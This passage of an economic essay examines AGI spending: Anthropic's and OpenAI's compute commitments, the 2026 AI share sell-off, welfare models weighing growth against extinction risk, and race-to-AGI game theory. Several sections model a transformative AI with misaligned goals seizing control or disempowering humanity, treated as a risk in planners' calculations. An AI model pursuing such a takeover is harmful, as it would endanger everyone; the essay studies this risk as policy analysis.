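Even so, Amodei was right not to buy $1 trillion of compute. Growth of 47% a quarter is only about 4.7-fold a year. If Anthropic kept growing at that pace for another 14 months, its revenue would be running at about $490 billion a year at the end of 2027, and a company committed to paying $1 trillion for compute would fail. Anthropic itself told investors to expect slower growth. Amodei still bought too little compute for 2026, which cost Anthropic some margin and annoyed its customers, but bankruptcy would have been much worse.

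His model of profit also doesn't account for developers renting extra compute when demand is surprisingly high. He expected such demand to raise profits and squeeze research, but in the third quarter Anthropic rented extra compute at high prices, presumably to avoid taking chips away from its researchers. If every developer is short of chips at the same time, much of the gain from unexpected demand goes to whoever has chips to rent out.

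### Anthropic's $900 billion

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on American data centres (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). A year later its compute commitments were $900.9 billion, slightly above the earlier figure of $895 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). At first sight this looks like the behaviour Amodei had criticised.

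The commitment is less alarming because the payments are spread over many years. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $451.6 billion, including that first amount, is due by the end of 2030. Most of the rest is spread over 2031 to 2045, averaging at most about $30 billion a year. The spending that Amodei refused to consider in February was much larger, at $1 trillion every year for five years.

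Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments includes $213.8 billion that is conditional or can be terminated, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that the company expects to pay for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

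Amodei defended the commitments on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He said they looked smaller relative to the company's cash and yearly revenue, and that Anthropic tended to forecast its compute needs conservatively (Eastmoney's *Anthropic CEO为9000亿美元AI投入承诺辩护*, 2026). The same day, he told CNBC that predicting how much compute the company would need was difficult (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult*, 2026).

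Amodei's defence is strong for the first year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total is more than three times the $70.7 billion bill. Anthropic could get through a year with no growth, so it passes the test he set in February.

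It is weaker for the years after that. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year, well above current revenue. Anthropic spent 57% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. To keep the later payments to the same share, it would need revenue of about $205 billion a year, two and a half times October's rate. It will surely sign more contracts by then if it wants to stay at the frontier.

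The Financial Times arrived at a much higher figure, $602 billion a year. According to EconoTimes, it treated the commitments as $1 trillion of invested capital that should earn 20% after tax, or $200 billion. That requires $241 billion of operating profit at a 17% tax rate, and $602 billion of revenue at a 40% operating margin. This method probably overstates the revenue needed, because a good part of the commitments is rent. Anthropic will deduct the rent as a cost before it reports any profit, so treating it as capital too counts it twice. But the 40% margin is generous. At the 15% that Anthropic reported for the third quarter, the same method gives $1.6 trillion.

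Anthropic's customers have promised it very little in return. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, little more than 1% of what it has since committed to spend. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a guaranteed minimum. Pricing is a further risk, since contract discounts and price cuts on new models reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million in the third quarter.

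### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has disclosed less, and Fortune (2026) doesn't expect it to list its shares until 2027. Fortune reports that OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion by late 2025, but in early 2026 the company was reportedly aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. The two figures needn't conflict, since the deals may run past 2030 and include capacity that OpenAI never takes up. Nvidia said in August that OpenAI had committed to deploying Nvidia chips through 2030. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) puts that commitment at about 12 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, data centres with that capacity would cost about $456 billion to build.

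OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic spent almost $3 per dollar earned that year, but only $1.03 by the third quarter of 2026. Because a year of very fast growth can change these ratios so much, past losses are a poor guide to whether a developer can afford its plans.

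### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Even so, investors became nervous in the autumn. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Nvidia's shares lost almost 29% in the month to 17 November. Several medium-sized companies put off listing their shares, according to The Information's *Wall Street and Silicon Valley Split Over AI’s Price Tag*.

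One worry was that revenue is far smaller than spending. Another was debt, especially at the "neoclouds", young companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Duprey reports that CoreWeave, one of the biggest, lost $709 million in a quarter, and that net debt at another, IREN, had jumped to $4.43 billion. Patience adds that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding around 15%, a rate lenders demand when they think they may not be repaid.

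Neoclouds' troubles also affect developers, who may order the right amount of compute and not get it. Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a lease deadline, and up to $44.6 billion of compute from Nscale depends on financing that nobody has found yet.

The industry also depends on very few buyers. Nvidia expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from AI developers that it supports with its own balance sheet. If one of them fails, Nvidia loses both a customer and an investment. At an event held by the news site Semafor on 16 November, Altman warned that many companies were now making chips and talking to their suppliers "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". If three chipmakers each plan to sell OpenAI the same ten gigawatts, their suppliers will prepare for thirty gigawatts of demand.

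Altman added that he still expected demand for computing to keep growing, but worried about shorter periods when supply and demand might not match. He had an interest in voicing this worry, because a large buyer gets better prices from sellers who are afraid of being left with unsold stock. In September he had told an interviewer that he wasn't worried about OpenAI's own plans, only about "the world's compute buildout plans". Every developer can believe this about itself, but they can't all be right if they are counting on the same customers.

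There was no sign of a glut yet. AMD said that demand exceeded supply, and the memory-chip maker Micron had already committed more than 75% of its shipments for financial year 2027. But those orders reflect what buyers thought they would need when they placed them, and Micron said it couldn't see when supply and demand would balance.

Investors were still willing to buy some AI shares. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed above $97 on the first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Patience estimates that the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so the closing price implies about $1.75 trillion. Fortune calculated in August that large technology companies traded at 25 to 34 times their yearly earnings. Buyers at the closing price were counting on growth, because Anthropic would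 need annual profits of roughly $52 billion to $70 billion to match those multiples, and its adjusted operating income in the third quarter was $2.5 billion.

### How a bubble and AGI can both happen

Whether AI is a bubble is largely separate from whether AGI is coming, though people often argue as if the first question settled the second. AI is a bubble if investors have paid more than they will get back, which depends on when the revenue arrives and who receives it.

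Suppose, using Amodei's figures, that a developer commits to $1 trillion a year of compute from the end of 2027, and the technology works as promised but a year late. Revenue is only $100 billion when the bills start, so the developer goes bankrupt during 2028. AGI and the demand for it arrive at the end of that year, but the people who funded the developer have already been ruined, and whoever bought the data centres from the receivers makes a fortune.

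Zuckerberg described the same pattern in railways and the fibre-optic cables of the dot-com boom. He said both proved extremely valuable, but companies took on too much debt and many went out of business after a temporary setback. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, compares AI to the biotech bubble of the 1990s, in which investors as a group lost money but the world got a few life-saving drugs.

Investors can also lose money when the timing is right, if rivals copy the result and drive prices down so that most of the gain goes to customers.

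The comparison with railways has a weakness, because track and cable were still useful decades after the crashes, while an AI chip is out of date within several years. If AGI came five years after a crash, the buildings and power lines would still be worth having, but most of the chips wouldn't. Pichai's argument about long useful lives is therefore stronger for buildings and power lines than for chips, which are a large share of a data centre's cost.

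Overspending could bring AGI closer while funding lasts. In Amodei's model, a developer that overestimates demand loses its investors' money but has more chips for research, which lead to better AI models. After a crash, lenders would charge more, suppliers would cancel factories, and developers would have to rely on revenue from customers. For Anthropic, at least, that revenue now nearly covers its costs.

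## Would society gain from spending more, once the risk of catastrophe is counted?

To assess whether AGI would be worth the money to everyone, and not only to its funders, economists imagine a social planner who chooses spending to maximise the welfare of the whole population. The planner spends far more on AI than the world does now in models that leave out catastrophe, but may refuse to build AGI at all in models that include it. The choice depends heavily on non-technical assumptions, such as how much a rich person gains from becoming richer.

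### GATE and the planner's $25 trillion

In March 2025 Epoch AI published GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop:

1. The planner invests part of the world's output in chip factories and data centres, and in research on hardware and software.
2. The investment produces "effective compute", which is processing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Better hardware helps only the machines built afterwards, while better software helps every machine already running.
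3. The planner divides effective compute between training and inference. Training widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and inference runs the "digital workers" that do them.
4. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output. People consume some of it, and the planner reinvests the rest.

An economy that doubles its factories soon runs short of workers because it can't manufacture people. Growth speeds up once the economy can turn its output into digital workers, because a shortage of workers no longer stops it from expanding.

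The tasks that AI can't do still hold the economy back. If software draws up the plans for a house in a second, bricklayers still need months to build it. Economists usually represent such bottlenecks with a formula for the total amount of useful labour:

*L* = (average of *x*<sup>ρ</sup> over all tasks)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *x* is the work that goes into each task, and the more negative ρ is, the more the scarcest kinds of work limit the total. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives GATE's default ρ as −0.65. With that value, if AI could do 30% of tasks in unlimited amounts and everyone moved to the other 70%, there would be 2.5 times as much useful labour as before. There would be 5.8 times as much with half of all tasks automated, and about 345 times as much with 90% automated.

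In the model's default run, the world economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, compared with about 3% in recent decades. Such large gains from partial automation surprised the model's builders.

Potlogea and Ho report that the planner's best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The result barely changed when they assumed that developers capture only part of the benefits of AI research. When they also added a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, the best investment fell to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion.

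The $25 trillion was about 55 times the roughly $450 billion that five of the largest technology companies spent on capital in 2025. The planner's lower figure is still about 16 times the $1 trillion a year that Epoch expected for 2026.

The planner spends so quickly because full automation would be so valuable. Potlogea and Ho point out that it would capture much of the world's $50 trillion wage bill. Spending $25 trillion to bring full automation forward by a year might therefore pay for itself.

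The wage bill is a better guide to what investors could earn than to what society would gain. When a machine's owner receives money that used to go to a worker, that money is only transferred, so society gains only the extra output and the worker's free time. GATE doesn't count the transfer as a gain because its planner maximises consumption, but the planner acts for one "representative household" that both loses the wages and owns the machines. Most real households would lose the wages and own few machines.

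### How far to trust the figure

In the announcement for its paper *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI calls the model's immediate shift of a fifth of world output into AI unrealistic and recommends reading the results as a qualitative picture. This is partly because the model assumes that software can replace people in every job without extra equipment such as robots. Potlogea and Ho also consider it extremely unlikely that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, as it does in the model's default run.

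Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for why investors spend so much less than the planner. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or may be following one another. Potlogea and Ho can't tell which explanation matters most, and they allow that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. One obstacle is a physical shortage of compute. Amodei said there wasn't enough even for a smaller order. GATE includes a cost for expanding quickly, but it is evidently too small.

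Other critics think the model is too cautious because it leaves out progress in other technologies and the possibility that AI could rapidly improve its own software. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the results should move people at least somewhat towards thinking that the world invests too little, before accounting for the harms. The model can't support a much stronger conclusion, because it misses actual spending by a factor of 50 for reasons its builders can't identify. It therefore can't show whether the right amount is half or double what companies now spend.

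The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, expected it to become a benchmark for its treatment of hardware and software. His main worry was that the model holds ρ constant. An AI system that makes an experienced lawyer more productive by doing routine work might later supervise or replace the lawyer. He thought allowing for such changes could alter the model's predictions considerably.

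Golub also noticed that the externalities in GATE are all benefits. AI research may lead to political instability or loss of control over weapons, and developers don't pay for those harms. He concluded that slowing down "may be socially good". Even without such harms, he wrote, companies may overinvest to secure monopoly profits in a market where the winner takes nearly everything.

### Small gains so far

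Many economists expect much less from AI. Potlogea and Ho contrast their results with Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably take over just under 5% of tasks in a decade, then multiplied that share by the savings on each task. With so few tasks automated, the loop in GATE would barely begin.

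An extra 2% of US GDP is roughly $600 billion a year. That is an annual return of about 6% on the $10.3 trillion Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts for the buildout, before the cost of replacing outdated chips. Even counting the gains to customers abroad, the buildout would be a poor use of the money. But Acemoglu's estimate doesn't apply to AGI, which by definition could do far more than 5% of tasks. His estimate and GATE differ mainly in how much they assume AI will be able to do within a decade.

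Measured gains are also small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

The 0.3% comes from building data centres, not from using them, and spending as much on empty warehouses would also raise GDP for a while. Productivity is a better test of whether AI is worth its cost. Weak productivity gains fit Acemoglu's view, but they don't rule out GATE, in which the planner invests years before most of the benefits arrive. They do count against GATE's default timetable, which has 23% growth in 2027.

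### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones of Stanford University added the risk of extinction to a much simpler model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He chose both numbers for illustration and says that he made up the risk. The planner should keep the AI running as long as

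δ × *v* ≤ *g*

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. With δ at 1% and *g* at 10%, running the AI for a year brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of life worth 1% × 6 = 6%, so the planner switches it on.

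As people get richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption. The planner stops when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, the number economists use to describe how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

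With γ at 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. People then consume 55 times as much as today if they survive, but there is a 33% chance that they don't. With γ at 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost starts at 12%, and the planner never switches the AI on in any of these cases.

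When γ is above 1, wealth cannot raise welfare past a certain ceiling. On Jones's scale with γ at 2, an average American life today scores 6 and the ceiling is 7. Infinite wealth would raise that score by only a sixth, so a planner who otherwise expected consumption to stand still would accept at most a 14% risk of catastrophe (1 − 6/7) to get it. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of that improvement anyway, which lowers the maximum acceptable risk to 7%.

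In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-off risk at the moment people adopt the technology. These are the largest risks that the planner accepts:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column shows the effect of medicine. In the model, halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and the planner weighs those extra years directly against the years lost to extinction. Unlike extra consumption, extra years don't lose value as they accumulate. If γ is 2 or more, which Jones finds more plausible than 1, doubling life expectancy would justify a 10% risk of extinction, but almost no increase in wealth would.

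The planner's answer also depends on whose income the model uses. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so in Jones's model they would accept a larger risk than rich people, a difference that a calculation based on American incomes leaves out.

Jones noted that the planner might do better to wait while researchers made AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses and safety progress to the model. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

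### A threshold of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much stricter result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. P(doom) is informal shorthand for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In their model, a planner can keep humans in charge of an economy that grows by 1.75% a year, or build transformative AI, which does all economically valuable work better than people and takes over the main decisions. If the AI's goals fit human welfare, the economy grows by 30% a year, but if they don't, everyone dies immediately.

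In their baseline, γ is 1.5 and the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The planner then builds transformative AI only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and the discussion both give 0.28%.) With the same discount rate, the threshold varies as follows:

| γ | Threshold with 5% growth | Threshold with 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
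| 0.7 | 40% | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 8.7% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 makes the planner about 40,000 times as strict at 30% growth. When γ is above 1, the growth rate matters much less because welfare is already close to its ceiling.

Growiec and Prettner say that most studies estimate γ to be above 1. Those estimates are based on how people respond to ordinary changes in income and risk, so applying them to an economy that doubles every two and a half years is a long extrapolation. Nobody has observed how much a person values being 55 times richer than an American is now.

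The threshold depends just as much on a less visible assumption, the value each model puts on an ordinary year of life. With γ at 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk even for 10% growth. That risk is thousands of times the figure in the table, and most of the gap comes from this assumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive. Their published thresholds fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks like a yearly income in dollars divided by a minimum of one dollar.

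At that level and with γ at 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the welfare that infinite wealth could give them, so they could gain almost nothing from a gamble. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's paper. Using Jones's value of 6 in the baseline, with everything else unchanged, raises the threshold from 0.28% to about 16%.

Whether the threshold is 0.28% or 16% changes which estimates of the risk are low enough to go ahead. Growiec and Prettner list p(doom) figures of 10–25% for Amodei, 10–20% for Elon Musk, 0.38% for a group of "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) and less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Even the superforecasters' figure is above the 0.28% threshold, but it is well below 16%, which falls within both Amodei's and Musk's ranges.

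Some considerations favour a stricter threshold. Both papers treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think extinction is much worse. Growiec and Prettner also consider a danger that may come later, from an AI system that starts out with good goals but can't correct them when circumstances change. Their planner would accept such a system even if it were certain to cause extinction eventually, as long as that happened at least 196 years after the takeover, or about 63 years with Jones's value of life. If the yearly risk keeps rising as people consume more, their baseline planner never builds the technology.

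Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, questions how likely extinction is even if the AI has the wrong goals. He compares a superintelligent system to a ruler who takes only part of what his subjects produce, because ruined subjects have nothing left to take. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the system or flee to a rival one, and the system doesn't care about the future. The argument is weaker for transformative AI, because a system that does every job better than people may have little use for what they produce. Even if people survived, living under such a system could count as an existential catastrophe by Growiec and Prettner's definition, which includes permanent disempowerment.

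### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AGI would lead to cures for ageing and most diseases, many of the people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked through this argument twice and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might live if humanity spread through space. An enormous number of these possible lives are lost with every year of delay, but extinction would prevent them all. A civilisation that could last a billion years would lose about 1% of its future to a delay of ten million years, the same expected loss as from one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom thought the future could be even longer, and concluded that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should care far more about safety than speed.

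Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive now. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, people would live for about another 1,400 years, until an accident or rare illness killed them. Launching it at once increases life expectancy if

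(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the risk that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

But few people have to choose between now and never. Bostrom therefore lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait and, in the meantime, die at the ordinary rate of 2.5% a year. A successful launch cuts that to 0.07%. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to

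*P* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

where *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the death rates before and after a launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula gives these results:

| Reduction in risk each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait, if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years |
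| 50% | 3.4% | 4 years |

Slow progress makes waiting pointless, while fast progress gets the job done quickly. The longest waits come in between.

Bostrom then adds refinements, including a discount on future years and a better quality of life after launch. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent.

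This would support spending heavily on reaching AGI, provided someone can enforce the pause. Heavy spending makes that harder, because a company with compute bills like Anthropic's can't easily leave its best product unused for two years. Governments could order a pause, but Bostrom thinks this carries more of the dangers he lists than a voluntary pause by the leading developer.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent. He objects first that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom himself had done so much to establish. Bostrom concedes in a preface to the version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that other important factors would have to be considered before deciding what was best overall. Häggström thinks this concession isn't enough, because policymakers may act on the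 analysis Bostrom chose to publish first.

Häggström also doubts that people want what the calculation assumes. He expects that most people would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. That is a guess, but the weakness is real, and Bostrom himself writes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom allows for this by applying a γ of 0.26 to years of life instead of consumption, but this lowers the highest acceptable risk in his simple case only from 97% to about 93%. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, whatever the calculation shows.

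Effective anti-ageing treatments might also come without AGI. Bostrom accepts that if people came to expect them from ordinary research or specialised AI, waiting 50 years for a safer AGI launch might make sense. His result depends on how likely that is, but he doesn't estimate it. A planner who wants AGI mainly for longer lives might do more good by spending some of the money on medical research.

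Counting future generations doesn't always favour caution, either. If AI brings only wealth, Jones's planner accepts less risk as the future gets more weight, and eventually none. If it also halves death rates, the planner accepts a risk of more than 90% in one case, because all later generations live longer too. Part of this result comes from the population growing faster for ever. In a simpler case with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%. But these calculations compare AI now with no AI at all. If safer AI could come 50 years later, nearly all future generations would get the longer lives anyway, and waiting would mostly harm people alive today.

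### Why the models don't contradict each other

A planner who had to consider both the cost of AGI and its danger would go ahead if

(1 − *p*) × *V*<sub>AI</sub> − cost > *V*<sub>0</sub>

where *p* is the probability of extinction, *V*<sub>AI</sub> is the value of a future in which AGI succeeds, and *V*<sub>0</sub> is the value of a future without it. GATE sets *p* to zero and works out how much to spend. Jones, and Growiec and Prettner in their threshold calculations, set the cost to zero and work out how much risk to accept. Someone can therefore believe that a safe AGI would justify trillions of dollars a year and also that nobody should build the AGI on offer.

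The amount worth spending falls as the risk rises. In Jones's example with 10% growth and γ at 2, a successful AI makes the future about 5% more valuable. A 1% risk of extinction cancels a fifth of that gain, and a 4.9% risk cancels all of it. If the risk is higher still, the planner would reject the technology even if it were free.

A planner could also lower the risk, *p*, by putting some of the money into safety research. More money for capabilities research might raise it by leaving researchers less time to learn how to control AGI. By Bostrom's figures for people now alive, when the risk is already low, bringing AGI forward by a year is worthwhile if an extra year of safety work would have reduced the risk by less than about 2.4 percentage points. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage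 point. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety work reduces the risk, so a planner can't yet use either rule to set a budget. A planner could at least choose one pace for the whole world, which no company or government can do alone.

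## Does competition between companies and countries justify spending more?

Many people who want more money for AGI give as their main reason that a company or government that slows down can't be sure its rivals will too. They assume that whoever builds AGI first will gain a lasting advantage, that rivals will carry on regardless, and that a bigger budget improves their own side's chances. If they are right, each side does better by spending more, whatever the other does. Both may still end up worse off than if they had agreed to go slowly, because the extra spending adds danger and gives neither side much of a lead.

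### The logic of a race

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose that winning the race to AGI is worth 100 to a country, sharing AGI on equal terms is worth 70, coming second is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. The probability of catastrophe is 5% if both countries go slowly and 20% if either races. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Each country can then expect the following average payoffs.

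| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 66.5 | 16 |
| Race | 80 | 48 |

Racing is the better choice in both columns, so both countries race and get 48, when they could have had 66.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In this example, the result changes if racing carries more than a 33.5% risk of catastrophe. At 40%, racing against a slow rival would be worth only 60, less than the 66.5 from going slowly together. Each country would then go slowly if it trusted the other to do the same, but it would still race against a rival that raced. Someone who puts the risk above 33.5% therefore has more use for a way to check what the rival is doing than for a bigger budget.

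### Two models of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known formal model of a race to AGI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds AGI, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to do so itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe.

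A team that is behind can overtake by dropping its precautions, but it will do so only if it prefers a riskier victory of its own to a safer one by the leader. The leader therefore cuts its own precautions until overtaking is no longer worthwhile. When two teams know each other's capability, the winner ends up with

safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.3, so the chance of catastrophe is 70%. Halving the enmity reduces that to 40%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams make matters worse, and, more surprisingly, that the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

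Capability costs nothing in this model, so the model can't be used to set a budget. But it suggests that how spending affects safety depends on who spends. A leader that spends to widen its lead can be more careful, while a follower that spends to catch up makes everyone less safe.

The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri added money in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). They treated the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research and only the winner gets the prize. A team's chance of winning is

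*P* = *a* × *x* / (*b* + *x* + *y*)

Here *x* is what the team spends, *y* is what its rival spends, *a* is the best chance of winning that the team's technology could give it, and *b* measures how hard the research is. The team wants the highest possible chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money.

If the prize is $1 trillion, *a* is 0.4 and *b* is $100 billion, a team on its own will spend $300 billion for a 30% chance of winning, at which point the expected prize equals the cost. A slightly weaker rival, with *a* at 0.35, would lose money if the two teams together spent more than $250 billion, so it stays out. In general, only the strongest team takes part, unless several are equally strong. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that there would probably never be many serious competitors, which they found somewhat reassuring given Armstrong's result.

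The outcome changes if the stronger team cares more about profit than winning. Alone, it would spend $100 billion for a 20% chance of success. This spending is low enough for the weaker team to compete, if that team still cares only about winning. The weaker team then spends about $206 billion and the stronger one about $44 billion. Competition raises total spending from $100 billion to $250 billion, but raises the chance that anyone succeeds only from 20% to 26%.

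Naudé and Dimitri also looked at intermediate prizes, for advanced systems that fall short of AGI. Suppose such a system is worth $200 billion and a team's best possible chance of building it is 60%. With this prize available, a lone team that wants above all to win spends $420 billion instead of $300 billion, and its chance of reaching AGI rises to 32%. They thought this would make public control of AI more urgent. Yet they also recommended that governments offer such prizes through public procurement, which makes sense only if a few well-funded teams are safer than a larger number of poorer ones.

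Developers already receive a very large intermediate prize, the money customers pay for systems short of AGI. All of Anthropic's revenue of $81 billion a year, for example, comes from such systems. Customers also pay several developers at once, which probably explains why at least five are competing when the model predicts one.

Their other proposal was a tax on the winner that rises with how dangerous its AGI turns out to be. In the example, a tax of 50% would cut the winning team's budget from $300 billion to $100 billion, and a tax of 75% would make it give up. But a government would have to judge how dangerous the AGI was in time to collect the tax. A flat tax on AI profits would avoid this problem, but it would discourage careful developers as much as reckless ones.

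### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a state programme modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. Its aim would be "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission did not say how much the programme should cost, but it wanted Congress to give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders first.

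Thórisson objected in *Laughable Madness* that money can't create a science that doesn't exist yet. The atomic bomb's designers had an established theory of the atom, but nobody has a good theory of intelligence. He compared the proposal to a Manhattan Project for alchemy in the 1100s and predicted that it would produce only a disappointing continuation of existing AI.

Historians have made this objection in more detail. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina wrote that the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics when it began in 1942. Its remaining problems were mostly engineering, such as separating enough of the right kind of uranium. The first bomb test showed that the project had succeeded, but researchers still don't agree on how they would recognise AGI.

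Events since then have weakened both objections. Neural networks have proved theorems without a theory of intelligence, and scaling laws let developers predict some of the improvement a larger budget will bring. The results have hardly been "disappointing". But the missing test still matters, because a government can't sensibly promise to pay whatever AGI costs when nobody can say how much that is or when to stop paying.

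Martin and Halina also doubted that anyone could raise as much money in peacetime as the Manhattan Project, which cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. Four American technology companies now expect to spend about 25 times that in one year. A new government programme on the scale of the original would add only 4% to their capital spending, so providing extra money is no longer the best reason to start one. A state could still bring the best researchers together under military secrecy, as the original project did, though Martin and Halina thought many supporters of AI would be aghast at this.

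The American effort to build an atomic bomb is relevant to other races because fear of a German bomb drove it, even though the German project was nowhere near a working weapon. The Allies couldn't know this at the time.

Another difficulty, raised in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is how China would react. A country that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance has a strong reason to stop it, first by hacking its training runs and eventually perhaps by attacking its data centres, which are hard to hide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected this threat to deter open bids for dominance, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a first strike. If they are right, a publicly announced AGI project could make the United States less secure however much it spent. China might instead spend more itself, which would be less dangerous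 but would cancel out much of the US advantage.

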